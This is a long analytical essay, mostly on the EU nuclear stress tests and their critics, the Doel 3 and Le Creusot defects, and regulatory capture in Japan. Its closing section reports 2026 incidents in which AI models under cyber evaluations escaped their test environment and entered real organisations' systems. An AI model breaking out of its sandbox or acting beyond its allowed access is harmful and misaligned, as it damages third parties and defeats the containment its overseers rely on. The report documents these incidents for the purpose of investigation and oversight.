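The third topical review will run from 2027 to 2031. Regulators have been discussing its topic, and ENSREG scheduled its last plenary meeting of 2026 for 3 December.

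## What outside critics and later plant defects showed the tests had missed

Most of the evidence so far came from regulators or reviewers they had nominated. Opponents of nuclear power, who had no such ties, searched the stress tests' rules and reports for faults. Less than two months after ENSREG endorsed the peer review, inspectors in Belgium began to find defects that no stress test report had mentioned.

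### Who the critics were

Greenpeace paid for the most detailed critique, *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants* (Wenisch and Becker, 2012), which covered about 30 reactors in ten countries. Greenpeace also chose the reactors. For each plant, Wenisch and Becker listed the weaknesses the regulator had described and those they thought it had ignored, then presented the peer review's findings alongside their own verdict. Their judgements were independent of the regulators, but they took most of their facts from the national reports.

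The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament commissioned an earlier study from Wolfgang Renneberg's nuclear safety consultancy. In *The European “Stress test” for Nuclear Power Plants*, Renneberg examined the specification while operators were still responding to it. He concluded that it could not produce the comprehensive risk assessment that the EU's leaders had called for. Wenisch and Becker adopted many of his objections.

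Both clients wanted Europe to give up nuclear power, so they had a reason to look for faults, just as operators had a reason to look for safety margins. Austria's government was also sceptical, but it had experts inside the review.

In autumn 2011, Patricia Lorenz of Friends of the Earth Europe read the first national progress reports and objected that Romania still judged seismic safety against an earthquake expected about once in 1,000 years. The official reviewers raised the same problem months later.

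### Operators who assessed themselves

The critics' most basic complaint was that operators had assessed their own plants, and that regulators had then reviewed plants they had been calling safe for years. Some national reports support this complaint. According to Wenisch and Becker, Slovenia's regulator added its own summary and conclusions to a report by the operator of the Krško plant and sent it to Brussels as the national report. Germany's environment ministry wrote that the operators' safety margins were plausible but "cannot be verified in line with the normal regulatory standards".

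The checks on the operators' work had to fit into two months. Renneberg thought a regulator would normally need several years to examine so many engineering judgements. The short time weakens the usual defence of relying on operators, which is that they have the data and bear the legal responsibility, and that others checked their work. That defence is otherwise reasonable.

He also predicted that the peer review would find only evident deficiencies, because experts would be reluctant to criticise colleagues in public. This was a little too pessimistic, as the reviewers raised points that were not obvious from a first reading of a national report. The times quoted for controlling a severe accident at Almaraz in Spain seemed too long to them, and they recommended more technical staff for the Spanish regulator. On their visit to Belgium, they learned that nobody had shown that a 500-cubic-metre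 fuel tank at Tihange 1 would survive an earthquake, and they asked for an analysis of the fire or flood that might follow if it burst.

In a June 2012 digest of the study, Greenpeace also complained that the tests took place only on paper. That was true of the foreign reviewers at most plants, but less true of national regulators. In Spain, the regulator and the operators inspected the equipment a plant would need in a blackout, and Almaraz tested running its steam-driven pumps by hand without battery power. Wenisch and Becker had not inspected the equipment themselves.

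The critics had a stronger objection to the operators' accident scenarios. The Czech national report analysed a blackout assuming that everything else at the plant was working and that no earthquake, fire or flood had happened just before or after it. But an earthquake or flood is one of the more likely reasons for a plant to lose both the grid and its generators. A crew that could connect a mobile pump in two hours under normal conditions might need much longer on a site covered in water and rubble.

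### No pass mark

The tests had no pass mark, so no plant could fail them. Greenpeace wrote that they seemed designed, "whether intentionally or otherwise, not to be failed". Renneberg objected that the specification set no minimum safety margin, so nobody could use the results to decide which plants to close.

Time pressure is a weak excuse for not setting a scale of robustness, because Germany had already set one. Its Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the federal government, reviewed the country's plants in the two months after Fukushima. It defined a basic level that every plant had to meet and three robustness levels above it. To reach the first robustness level for flooding, a plant had to withstand water one metre above its design flood.

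A better reply is that a scale based on margins favours plants with a weak design basis. The riverside plant in the earlier example has a design flood of 6 metres and a generator room that floods at 7, so it would just reach the first German level. If its regulator had accepted a design flood of 5.5 metres, it would have a margin of 1.5 metres and pass comfortably, with no change to its doors or walls. The problem was smaller in Germany, where design floods all have a return period of 10,000 years. A European pass mark would first have needed a common return period, which the member states have never agreed on.

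### Subjects the tests left out

Several objections concerned what the specification left out.

**Ageing, management and training.** Wenisch and Becker, who studied reactors with an average age of 28 years, objected that the tests assumed every pipe, valve and vessel was in place and free of faults, although operating experience showed otherwise. Renneberg added that the tests did not require reports on a plant's safety management or the quality of its training, though France chose to cover human and organisational factors. Regulators could answer that periodic safety reviews cover these subjects, and that five months was too short to repeat those reviews. But the margins calculated in 2011 were reliable only if the equipment was in the condition assumed. ENSREG later chose ageing for its first topical review, which suggests that regulators also saw the gap.

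**Aircraft crashes and sabotage.** ENSREG argued that attacks, including deliberate crashes, were a matter for other authorities. Renneberg replied that aircraft also crash by accident, so a crash is a safety question whatever its cause. The May 2011 compromise covered crashes only implicitly, according to Lorenz. It covered the loss of power if a crash cut the plant's power lines, but not a crash that broke open the containment.

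The Belgian regulator, FANC, covered aircraft crashes, explosive gases and hacking in a separate national report, which it did not submit to international peer review. According to Wenisch and Becker's summary of the results, a crash at Doel or Tihange could send debris into the containment and would very probably disable the cooling. The core could then melt inside an open containment, with a large release of radioactive material soon afterwards. The operator, Electrabel, said that no cyber-attack could disable the safety functions, but this was only an engineering judgement, and FANC wanted outside IT specialists to check it. The critics had the better case here because Belgium was able to publish its main findings, so secrecy doesn't fully explain why other countries left the subject to a closed working group.

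**Emergency plans outside the plant.** The Doel plant is 15 kilometres from Antwerp, and Wenisch and Becker considered a timely evacuation nearly impossible. The Peer Review Board acknowledged "a strong demand for a European initiative" but said this was outside its mandate. At the second public meeting, in May 2012, the Board announced a study to identify which institutions were responsible for emergency planning in each EU country, so apparently nobody at the European level had a complete list more than a year after Fukushima. This was a serious gap for people living near the plants, but it is weak evidence against nuclear regulators, because they are often not in charge of evacuations.

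### Three plants, two verdicts

Wenisch and Becker and the official reviewers mostly agreed on the facts about individual plants, but they sometimes drew very different conclusions.

At Tihange, the reviewers had found weak margins against flooding from the Meuse. The national report gave unusually precise figures for what would happen as the river rose.

| River flow (m³ per second) | Return period | Consequence |
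|---|---|---|
| 2,615 | Not given | Water reaches the level of the site |
| 2,800 | About 400 years | Water enters every building of Tihange 1 except the reactor building |
| 2,900 | About 600 years | Tihange 1 loses its auxiliary feedwater, which cools the reactor after a shutdown |
| 3,000 | Not given | Tihange 2 loses its auxiliary feedwater |
| 3,000–3,300 | Not given | Tihange 3 loses its normal cooling |
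| 3,488 | 10,000 years | Up to 1.7 metres of water covers the site |

Beyond these points, the crew would have to rely on last-resort pumps and generators and move around the site by boat.

The history of the design flood partly answers a question that the European Commission's summary left open. Nobody seems to have chosen a 400-year flood as the standard. The original designers followed a civil engineering rule and added 20 percent to the highest flow on record. The floods of 1993 and 1995 nearly reached that figure, and the reassessment that followed applied the same rule to the new record. Only the latest periodic safety review calculated a 10,000-year flood. The fault was more the repeated use of a poor method after two clear warnings than a deliberate acceptance of risk.

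The official reviewers told FANC to concentrate on carrying out the planned improvements. These included a flood wall, which the operator did not expect to install before 2014. Wenisch and Becker wanted Tihange 1 shut immediately and the other two reactors taken offline until the flood protection was complete. If the wall took three years, the chance of a 400-year flood in the meantime was about 0.75 percent:

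1 − (1 − 1/400)^3 ≈ 0.0075

Such a flood would not necessarily have caused an accident, because the operator's emergency plan started at a forecast flow of 2,500 cubic metres per second, early enough to shut the reactors down. The case for closing Tihange 1 permanently because of floods was weak, since a wall could solve the problem. But the critics were right that the reviewers had judged the plant mainly on how it would be after planned improvements. They had a good argument for stopping the reactors at least until the operator had shown that its last-resort equipment would work on a flooded site.

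At Doel, the official reviewers considered the flood protection adequate, while Wenisch and Becker called the margins insufficient. The site stands on a raised platform behind an embankment on the river Scheldt. A storm with a return period of 1,700 years could start to damage the embankment, which would fail in a later storm if nobody had repaired it. In the worst case the operator studied, the embankment would break with the river 85 centimetres above the design flood level. Water would reach the first buildings after about an hour and stand 20 to 50 centimetres deep around several of them.

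Wenisch and Becker pointed out that 85 centimetres would fall short of the first German level, and that Doel relied on sandbags and mobile barriers. The reviewers had more usefully checked that, with 20 centimetres of water on the site, each reactor would still have at least one of its two sets of safety systems above water. The reviewers had the better case on this point, although an hour is not long to place sandbags around several buildings, and the deeper water in the operator's worst case makes that conclusion less certain.

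The reviewers praised the robustness of Swiss plants in general but noted that the Mühleberg plant was an exception because it had no fully independent source of cooling water. Wenisch and Becker unfairly treated the general praise as a verdict on Mühleberg and rejected it. But they also pointed out that all the emergency cooling pumps stood in one space 11 metres below ground, with no walls between them, so a burst pipe inside the building could flood them all. The stress tests asked about floods from outside, so a reviewer who followed the specification could easily miss this weakness. The critics had the stronger case on the pumps. They also noted that new research put the return period of an earthquake stronger than the plant's design basis at only about 1,700 years.

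The critics' predictions were less reliable than their reading of the reports. Belgium planned to close its reactors by 2025, and Wenisch and Becker assumed that FANC would not demand expensive improvements for Doel's remaining years. FANC (2019) explains that protecting the plants better against floods, earthquakes and severe accidents required further studies and major work on site. The operator, Engie Electrabel, says in *The stress tests in Belgium* that it has since built the wall at Tihange and fitted filtered vents to every reactor building. It puts the total cost at about €200 million, or just under €29 million for each of the seven reactors. The programme was substantial, though its cost per reactor was slightly below the lowest figure in the European Commission's 2012 estimate.

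### The flaws at Doel 3

In June 2012, inspectors examined the reactor vessel at Doel 3, two months after the Peer Review Board had reported only minor deviations from plants' licences. The vessel holds the fuel and its cooling water, and a plant's emergency cooling systems could not make up for a large break in it.

The inspection was part of the reactor's third ten-yearly outage. It used ultrasound to look for cracks just beneath the vessel's inner lining, because inspectors had found such cracks at Tricastin in France. According to FANC (2013), nobody had used this type of inspection in Belgium before. It found no such cracks, but it picked up several thousand signs of flaws in the steel itself, and a second inspection in July found more deeper in the wall. In September, inspectors found similar flaws, though fewer, in Tihange 2, whose vessel has the same design and construction.

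FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015) gives the most likely cause as hydrogen flaking, in which hydrogen left in the steel during manufacture forms small internal cracks. The cracks lay almost parallel to the surface of the wall, so the magnetic surface checks at the factory, which only detect cracks at right angles to the surface, found nothing. Inspections after manufacture concentrate on the welds. After the discovery, INRAG, an international group of nuclear risk experts, called in its statement *Pressure Vessel Cracking* for checks beyond the weld regions in every reactor vessel worldwide.

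Both reactors stayed shut while Electrabel tried to prove they were safe. FANC considered the company's first attempt, in December 2012, incomplete and demanded more tests and analyses. It approved a restart in May 2013, on condition that Electrabel finish the remaining work by the next refuelling outages.

In February 2014, tests done as part of that work suggested that the ultrasonic equipment had not measured the flaws correctly. In March, a piece of steel with similar flaws, taken from a rejected steam generator, became much more brittle under radiation than expected. The reactors shut down again. A new inspection with more sensitive settings detected significantly more flaws than the one in 2012. But when engineers compared the two inspections at the same settings, they found no evidence that the flaws had grown.

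FANC then brought in a panel of nine specialists from seven countries and asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States to make its own calculations. The laboratory's *ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2* describes a detailed review that found the vessels had ample margins against cracking. FANC disclosed that the laboratory had done some calculations for Electrabel in 2012 and 2013, so it was not a complete outsider. In November 2015, FANC allowed both reactors to run until they were 40 years old. It required another inspection after the next operating cycle and then at least one every three years.

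The stress tests almost certainly could not have found the flaws. Operators had to list the known ways in which a plant fell short of its licence, and nobody knew about these flaws. Detecting them required a special ultrasonic scanner and an empty reactor, so no reviewer could have found them by reading a national report or visiting a plant. The review also covered 17 countries in under four months, far too little time to settle a question that took experts three years for two vessels.

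The Greens/EFA group presented an update of its *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in Belgian Nuclear Plants Doel-3 and Tihange-2* (2013) as evidence of the "ineffectiveness" of the stress tests. This is unfair to the reviewers, because nobody had asked them to examine the steel, but it is a fair warning against treating the tests as a general certificate of safety. Wenisch and Becker had warned in May 2012 that the tests assumed sound equipment, and the discovery of the flaws at Doel began the following month. But their concern was ageing, and they had singled out Doel 1 and 2 and Tihange 1 for immediate closure. The flaws were found in two younger reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, and dated from manufacture.

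The case is better evidence about FANC than the peer review was. FANC showed signs of rigor when it kept two large reactors shut for long periods, rejected an incomplete safety case, and paid for calculations that might have contradicted its own earlier approval. But Doel 3 had run for 30 years before anyone in Belgium looked for flaws in this way, and the reason for looking came from France.

### False records at Le Creusot

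After hidden defects were found in the steel at Doel 3, problems emerged in French manufacturing records. In May 2016, ASN announced that the reactor builder Areva had found irregularities in about 400 manufacturing files from its forge at Le Creusot, some of them decades old. In some files, test results and other manufacturing data were altered or missing. Around 50 of the parts covered by the files were in use in French reactors.

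One was a steam generator at Fessenheim 2. The forge had made one section of the generator differently from how the file ASN received described it. ASN suspended the generator's certificate in July 2016, and the reactor did not restart until 2018. The generator was already installed when foreign experts visited Fessenheim in September 2012, during the extra round of stress test visits.

The peer reviewers had no realistic chance of noticing the false records from the Le Creusot forge. Operators labelled the documents they used in the stress tests, and the best label was for those validated during licensing. The false information had entered the records before licensing, so even a document with the best label could be wrong. Finding it required comparing the forge's internal files with what it had told its customers and the regulator, ASN. Areva did this only after ASN, prompted by a problem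 with the steel of the new Flamanville 3 reactor, pressed for a review of the forge's past work. Any peer review that starts from a regulator's report will carry over false records that the regulator has already accepted as true.

### Campaign groups in the fire review

Outside critics had a more regular role by the time of the second topical review, on fire protection. In 2011, according to Lorenz, WENRA did not acknowledge environmental groups' comments on its draft specification. In 2022, ENSREG replied to comments on the plans for the fire review and said whether they had led to changes.

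These groups belonged to the Joint Project, a network that follows nuclear policy. Joint Project's *Participation in the ENSREG Topical Peer Review II on Fire Protection* (2025) lists their requests: an extra public meeting halfway through, a standing group that included campaigners, summaries for non-specialists, and more translations. The network then hired Oda Becker, the co-author of the Greenpeace study, to read the national reports of Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. It submitted her questions in February 2024.

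Many of the countries' written answers were useful. Becker used them for the figures on fire's share of the accident risk at Kozloduy 5 and Temelín. Bulgaria also disclosed 84 defects in the fire safety systems of Kozloduy 5 and 6, and the Czech Republic counted 68 failures in Temelín's fire detection system in 2023. Poland admitted that its rules for research reactors fully matched only 10 of WENRA's 19 reference levels on fire. It also confirmed that it had no plans for a dedicated fire brigade at its Maria reactor, although the official reviewers also considered the lack of one a weakness.

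Hungary was less open. It replied that failures of fire protection equipment were outside the scope of the review, even though Bulgaria and the Czech Republic had answered the same kind of question. Becker took this as unwillingness to answer. Hungary's replies to the official reviewers' written questions also left some issues unresolved.

Bulgaria and the Czech Republic did not say how much radioactive material a severe fire or an aircraft crash might release. Bulgaria gave a yearly probability of about 1 in 3.7 million for a fire fed by the fuel of a large airliner at Kozloduy, but left out the consequences for people nearby. The two countries could have given a range for the releases, or explained why they had none. A single figure might have been unreliable, since the Board's summary noted that countries' estimates of releases from fires varied widely and needed more work.

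## Whether peer review can detect a captured regulator

The stress tests did not assess whether regulators were independent of the companies they oversaw. Operators reported on their plants and regulators reported on the operators, so anyone assessing the regulators' independence had to infer it from the quality of those reports. Critics of the tests mostly worked from the same documents and had the same difficulty.

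The European Commission examined the law on regulators separately, while the plant reviews were under way. In October 2012 it criticised the EU's minimal rules on independence and found that the list of powers every regulator must have was not explicit enough. It did not name any country where split responsibilities or a regulator's place inside a ministry had caused harm.

A regulator's place in government is at best a rough guide to whether it has been captured. Germany's national report was written by its environment ministry, whose job isn't to promote nuclear power. A separate agency with its own budget can still depend on the industry for data and recruits. The tighter rules in the 2014 directive make capture harder but don't show whether it has happened.

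### What the Japanese inquiry found

Japan is the best test of peer review, because foreign experts examined its regulator four years before the accident and a parliamentary inquiry examined it afterwards.

Japan's regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The inquiry into the accident, NAIIC, reported in July 2012 and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tepco. According to NAIIC, NISA and Tepco had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that Tepco had taken no precautions, but did not instruct it to take any. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told operators that they need not plan for a long power loss, and then asked them to write the justification for this.

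NAIIC also thought that Tepco's greater technical knowledge had helped it resist new rules. A regulator's shortage of expertise can therefore lead to capture, so the two are harder to separate in practice than in a definition.

NAIIC reached its verdict with hindsight, in a country that was angry with its nuclear industry. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four investigations into the accident, describes how the people who set up each one expected the others to be biased, which affected their choice of members and methods. But NAIIC could demand documents and questioned more than 1,000 people, so it had much better evidence than any visiting team of foreign regulators.

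### How an IAEA mission differs from the stress tests

In June 2007 NISA hosted a mission from the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which the IAEA had introduced the year before. On these missions, a team made up mostly of senior regulators from other countries compares the host country's nuclear laws and regulator with the IAEA's safety standards.

| | EU stress tests | IRRS mission |
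|---|---|---|
| Subject | How plants cope with extreme events, and the regulator's verdict on them | The regulator's legal powers, staff, procedures and inspections |
| Countries | 17 at once | One at a time |
| How it starts | A request from the EU's leaders, with voluntary participation | An invitation from the country |
| Who sets the scope | ENSREG and the Commission | The host country, with the IAEA |
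| Main evidence | National reports, written questions, a visit to one plant | A self-assessment, documents, interviews, watching an inspection |
| Follow-up | National action plans and two workshops | A second mission, if the country asks for one |

The 2009 nuclear safety directive describes its ten-yearly reviews in almost the same language as the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), including the phrase "neither an inspection nor an audit". A European regulator that invites one of these reviews therefore gets much the same kind of review that NISA had.

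The Japanese mission could look at the regulator much more closely than the stress test teams. Two IAEA staff members and ten experts from nine countries spent six days there, or 72 person-days, after a smaller team had done preparatory work in February. A stress test team of eight spent at most four days, or 32 person-days, in each country, and spent much of that time on the plant.

Some of the same people were involved in both the IRRS mission to Japan and the stress tests. André-Claude Lacoste of ASN led the mission and later proposed that Europe's regulators write the stress tests themselves. His agency had hosted the first full IRRS mission in 2006. Philippe Jamet, then a director at the IAEA, gave the closing remarks in Tokyo and later chaired the Peer Review Board.

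### What the reviewers saw in 2007

The IAEA team listed 17 good practices, 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions. NISA was attached to the industry ministry's energy agency, but the team called it "effectively independent" of that agency, as the safety standards required. On this point, the team suggested only that the law could make NISA's independence clearer.

This covered only part of what the standards require, which is independence both from every organisation that promotes nuclear technology and from those responsible for the plants. The ministry helped to promote nuclear energy, and its minister delegated powers to NISA and signed the licences. The team noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. It made no comparable finding about NISA's independence from the operators.

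NISA's staffing might have prompted more questions. The agency had about 350 people working on nuclear safety, in two main groups. Some were career ministry officials who would move to other departments of the ministry after about three years. The others were specialists hired in mid-career, mostly from the private sector, including operators and manufacturers. An investigator looking for capture would have asked whether either group could risk making enemies in the ministry or the industry. The team treated staffing as a matter of keeping expertise. It listed NISA's recruitment policy as a good practice and suggested different patterns of rotation.

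The team was more critical of inspections. By law, NISA's inspectors could inspect plants only at set times. They could enter a plant at other times, but in some cases they could continue inspecting only under what the team called a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended giving inspectors authority to inspect, question people and request documents at any time.

The team also saw that Japan had no legal rules for accidents beyond the design basis, because officials considered the plants safe enough already. Operators took measures against severe accidents voluntarily. This gap in the law mattered most in 2011, but the team only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. Neither this issue nor the inspectors' access was among the team's five high-priority points.

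Japan was also slow to learn from accidents abroad. The team found that operators and officials had trouble seeing the relevance of a foreign incident until something similar happened at home. In one example, debris clogged the sumps, the pits from which the pumps draw water, and put emergency cooling at risk.

The team's impression of NISA's relations with the industry was nearly the opposite of NAIIC's. The team thought NISA tended to "direct and overrule" operators without listening to them, and it wanted more mutual understanding and trust. It praised NISA's programme for managing relationships, which included meetings between NISA's director general and the presidents of the power companies.

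Both impressions could be accurate. A regulator can interfere in hundreds of small technical decisions and still give way when a measure would cost an operator a lot of money. Regular meetings with company presidents can help a regulator explain its demands, or help the presidents soften them. Reviewers can confirm from a calendar that the meetings took place, but not what people said at them.

The team also heard from a limited range of people. After the February visit, it planned to meet local governments and campaign groups as well as operators and officials. It then agreed on a list with NISA. The final list has officials, a government adviser, Tepco's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and two industry bodies, but no local governments or campaign groups. One of the industry bodies was the Federation of Electric Power Companies, which NAIIC later described as the channel Tepco used to fight new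 safety rules.

The reviewers found several signs of a weak or captured regulator, but they treated each as a separate administrative problem. Their standards gave them little reason to connect the signs, because a team working through requirements on staffing, inspection and rule-making will usually write a recommendation under each heading.

### What Japan did with the advice

After the accident, some people remembered the 2007 mission as tougher than it had been. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that an IAEA team that had just visited Japan wanted the regulator's independence and the clarity of roles preserved "in all circumstances", and added that the IAEA had given the same advice in 2007. The 2007 team did recommend clarifying the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, but it thought NISA was already independent enough.

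The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, written after the accident, also presents the 2007 mission favorably, noting in its opening paragraph that the team commended Japan for updating its laws.

| What the team saw in 2007 | What it asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors limited to set times | Recommendation: authority to inspect at any time | No action by January 2016, in place by January 2020 |
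| Overlapping roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission | Recommendation: clarify them | A new regulator replaced both in 2012 |
| NISA attached to the ministry's energy agency | Suggestion: state its independence more clearly in law | NISA stayed in the ministry until its abolition in 2012 |
| No legal rules for accidents beyond the design basis | Suggestion: keep developing an approach | Measures still voluntary in March 2011 |

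The recommendation on inspections is the clearest test of whether the advice had any effect. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted a later IAEA team, said Japan had never acted on it, according to the Associated Press's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). The change took until about 2020, despite a nuclear accident and the replacement of the regulator in the meantime. This is damning even without proof of capture, since the reform required no new technology and the reviewers had explained exactly what was wrong.

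A follow-up mission could have drawn attention to the delay, but Japan had to request one. According to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, a professional body, the government had not requested one, and the 2007 review had been limited in scope. The society contrasts this with Sweden's response to a 1992 incident at the Barsebäck plant, in which debris clogged the emergency cooling system. The incident did not become a disaster, but the head of the Swedish regulator still had outsiders examine how well his agency reviewed safety, and followed their advice. Regulators most in need of outside criticism are probably less likely to invite it, so a voluntary system will tend to miss them.

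Foreign experts reviewed NISA's work once more before it was abolished. In early 2012, an IAEA team examined how NISA was handling Japan's own post-Fukushima stress tests. According to the IAEA, the team met officials and the operator Kansai Electric Power, and visited the Ohi plant. *IAEA review of Japanese nuclear stress tests*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that the team made seven recommendations but also commended NISA for a high level of transparency. The IAEA's list of good practices included NISA's own checks of emergency measures inside the plants and its decision to observe the European tests.

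NAIIC published its verdict a few months later. Its verdict and the IAEA team's don't strictly contradict each other, because the IAEA team was judging a procedure and NAIIC was judging a relationship that had developed over decades. NISA may also have become stricter once the whole country was watching. But a captured regulator had produced stress tests that impressed foreign experts, so a good national report doesn't prove that a regulator is independent.

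### The new regulator's reviews

The 2007 mission covered only nuclear power plants, while the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) also covered research reactors, fuel and waste facilities, radiation sources and emergency preparedness. Philippe Jamet, by then a commissioner at ASN, led the 2016 team during its visit of nearly two weeks. He said that the new Nuclear Regulation Authority had "demonstrated its independence and transparency", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator*. The IAEA (2016) added that the authority needed more technical competence before more reactors restarted.

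This judgement was better supported than the one in 2007, because the new authority was no longer part of the industry ministry and had written new requirements for the plants. But the excerpted praise sounds much like the earlier praise, and reviewers who had once called NISA effectively independent should expect some doubt. The request for more competence may matter more for independence than it seems, given what NAIIC wrote about Tepco's advantage in knowledge.

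A follow-up team returned in January 2020. The Japan Times (2020) reported that the team welcomed the regulator's right to make unannounced inspections at any time, but that its leader, Ramzi Jammal, wanted the regulator to have more contact with the industry so that it could learn about safety problems earlier. The 2007 team had also wanted better relations with operators. Although this advice is sensible for a regulator that keeps its distance, it is dangerous for one that is already too close to the industry, so reviewers need to know how close the regulator is before they give it.

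### How scholars have read the stress tests

The small academic literature on the European tests is mostly about who gained authority from them, and does not measure how strict individual regulators were.

Saraç-Lesavre and Laurent (2019) use material from the tests and the later debate about EU rules to argue, in *Stress-Testing Europe*, that the tests restored the existing boundaries between regulators while letting European institutions see further into national affairs. They call this the "normalization of the crisis", meaning that an exceptional event became a matter for ordinary administration and law. The history of the tests supports their argument. National regulators kept the power to license and close plants, security stayed on a separate track, and the one-off review became a scheduled one with the Commission as an observer.

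*"Worst Cases" Reimagined in a Post-COVID Context* (Saraç-Lesavre and Schmid, 2021) describes how the Commission first lobbied for inspections, which would have let it see original data, rank reactors and publicly name the ones that fell short. Member states refused to give up that much authority and settled on peer review instead, which kept them in control of the results but made them more accountable to one another.

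Inspections of this kind would have been better at finding weak plants, and perhaps weak regulators. It is less certain that they would have found captured regulators. Original data might show that an operator's flood estimate was too low, but not why an official had accepted it.

Saraç-Lesavre and Schmid also compare Europe with the United States, where they argue that the industry effectively took control of the response. American operators designed a programme of spare pumps, generators and batteries, kept at the plants and at two regional depots, before the regulator had written guidelines. In Europe, regulators wrote the first draft of the tests. This is modest evidence that the industry did not run the European tests, although a captured regulator could write a draft that suits the industry without the industry's help.

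In *Formuler l'action publique en termes de tests*, Laurent, Saraç-Lesavre and Violle (2019) compare the nuclear tests with bank stress tests. They observe that the bank tests were meant to convince investors that banks were stable, and the nuclear tests to reassure the public that plants were safe. European intervention was centralised in banking but spread across the national authorities in nuclear power. In both sectors, they argue, the tests defined the crisis narrowly and shut out other ways of understanding it.

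Regulatory capture seems a good example of an explanation for Fukushima that the stress tests excluded. The specification treated the accident as a loss of power and cooling, whereas NAIIC described it as a failure of the people who were supposed to supervise the plant. Europe's regulators could not have known NAIIC's findings when they agreed on the specification in May 2011. But it was publicly known that NISA was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and they could have asked one another how such arrangements worked in their own countries. They may have left this out because they had very little time and knew much more about engineering than about institutions.

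### Whether reviewers go easy on one another

Most reviewers came from regulators that were themselves under review, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Dehousse, a law professor and a judge at the EU's General Court, thinks this affected their language. He writes that each regulator knew it depended on the others' good opinion, and that some sentences in the Peer Review Board's report are perfect examples of bureaucratic care. He picks out the statement that plant designs were robust "in most cases", and ironically calls the Board's conclusion on natural hazards a "work of art". He finds the Commission's October 2012 report less reassuring in style.

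Dehousse closely reads treaties, directives and official reports. This can show that the wording was cautious, but not what the reviewers would have written if they had nothing to fear from one another. The Board had other reasons for caution, since plants differ in design and its teams had verified very little on site. The passage Dehousse mocks also contains real criticism, including that very few countries had looked for cliff edges as ENSREG had asked. The Commission is an imperfect comparison too, because it wanted stronger EU powers and could gain from a harsher account.

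There seems to be no empirical study of whether nuclear peer reviewers go easy on one another. The stress tests would be a good subject for one. Researchers would need a full list of who sent which written question to whom. They could remove the names, have engineers rate how searching each question was, and check whether reviewers asked gentler questions of countries that would soon review them. Questions from Austria and the Commission, which had no reactors to defend, would provide a baseline.

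The Japanese mission is only one case, and leniency and ignorance explain it about equally well. Lacoste and his colleagues may have softened a judgement about fellow regulators. Or they may have believed what NISA and the operators told them, since they had six days and no power to demand letters or minutes. A stricter team would have been less lenient but would still have lacked the information.

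### From a weak report to a captured regulator

It is tempting to read a weak national report as a sign of capture. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The national report left out something important that the specification required.
2. The regulator had the time, staff, methods and legal powers to insist on it.
3. The regulator did not put the omission right afterwards, for instance by ordering the missing work with a deadline.
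4. It let the matter go because it was serving the operator's interests and not the public's.

If all four are true, the regulator was captured, at least on that issue.

There is strong evidence of omissions, especially the missing flood assessments. Lack of time does not excuse them, but the national reports contain too little information about staffing to rule out that a regulator was overstretched.

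What regulators did after the stress tests is often evidence in their favour. Britain's regulator ordered the missing work, and many others reported that the work missing in their countries was under way or planned. The measures still outstanding decades after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are better grounds for suspecting capture.

The stress tests provide almost no evidence about regulators' motives. A national report records what a regulator decided and sometimes the technical reason, but not who spoke to whom before the decision. In Japan, NAIIC could investigate this because it had documents and witnesses. Without similar evidence for a European country, the stress tests can't establish that its regulator was captured, or that Europe's regulators were all independent.

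Even as a clue, a weak flood chapter is worth little, because so many countries had one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one regulator in ten is captured, that 90 percent of captured regulators omit the flood assessment, and that 70 percent of the others do too. The chance that a regulator with a missing assessment is captured is then

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.125

The omission raises the estimated probability of capture from 10 percent to 12.5 percent, a change hardly worth reporting. If only 10 percent of the uncaptured regulators had left the assessment out, the omission would have raised the estimate to 50 percent. Reviewers looking for capture should therefore concentrate on failings that are rare among regulators, such as inspectors who depend on an operator's goodwill to do their job, and on advice that a regulator has ignored for years without a technical reason.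 The 2007 team found inspectors in that position in Japan, and a follow-up mission would have found advice ignored in that way.

Reviewers could also look for motive more directly, without the powers of a parliamentary inquiry. They could ask for every case in the past ten years in which the regulator's engineers proposed a costly safety measure and their managers dropped it, then interview the engineers without their managers present. They could ask where senior staff went after leaving, and meet local governments and critics whom the regulator did not choose. A captured regulator could refuse these requests or prepare its staff for the interviews, but a refusal would be unusual enough to be worth publishing.

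## How AI incidents were investigated in 2025 and 2026

No American or British authority licensed advanced AI models in 2026 the way ASN licenses reactors. When several companies' models broke into real computer systems that year, the first accounts came from the companies themselves or, in one case, from a government institute describing its own test.

### Break-ins during security tests

Developers test how much a model could help a hacker by giving it a fictional company's network and asking it to break in and find a hidden piece of data. The model works as an agent, planning its own steps and running programs for hours without a person's guidance. Testers usually switch off the filters that block misuse in the public version so that they can measure everything the model can do. The test is safe only while the model stays inside the fictional network.

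On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic, a rival developer, reacted. It began searching its own test records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. On 27 July it notified those organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, and it published its account on 30 July. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

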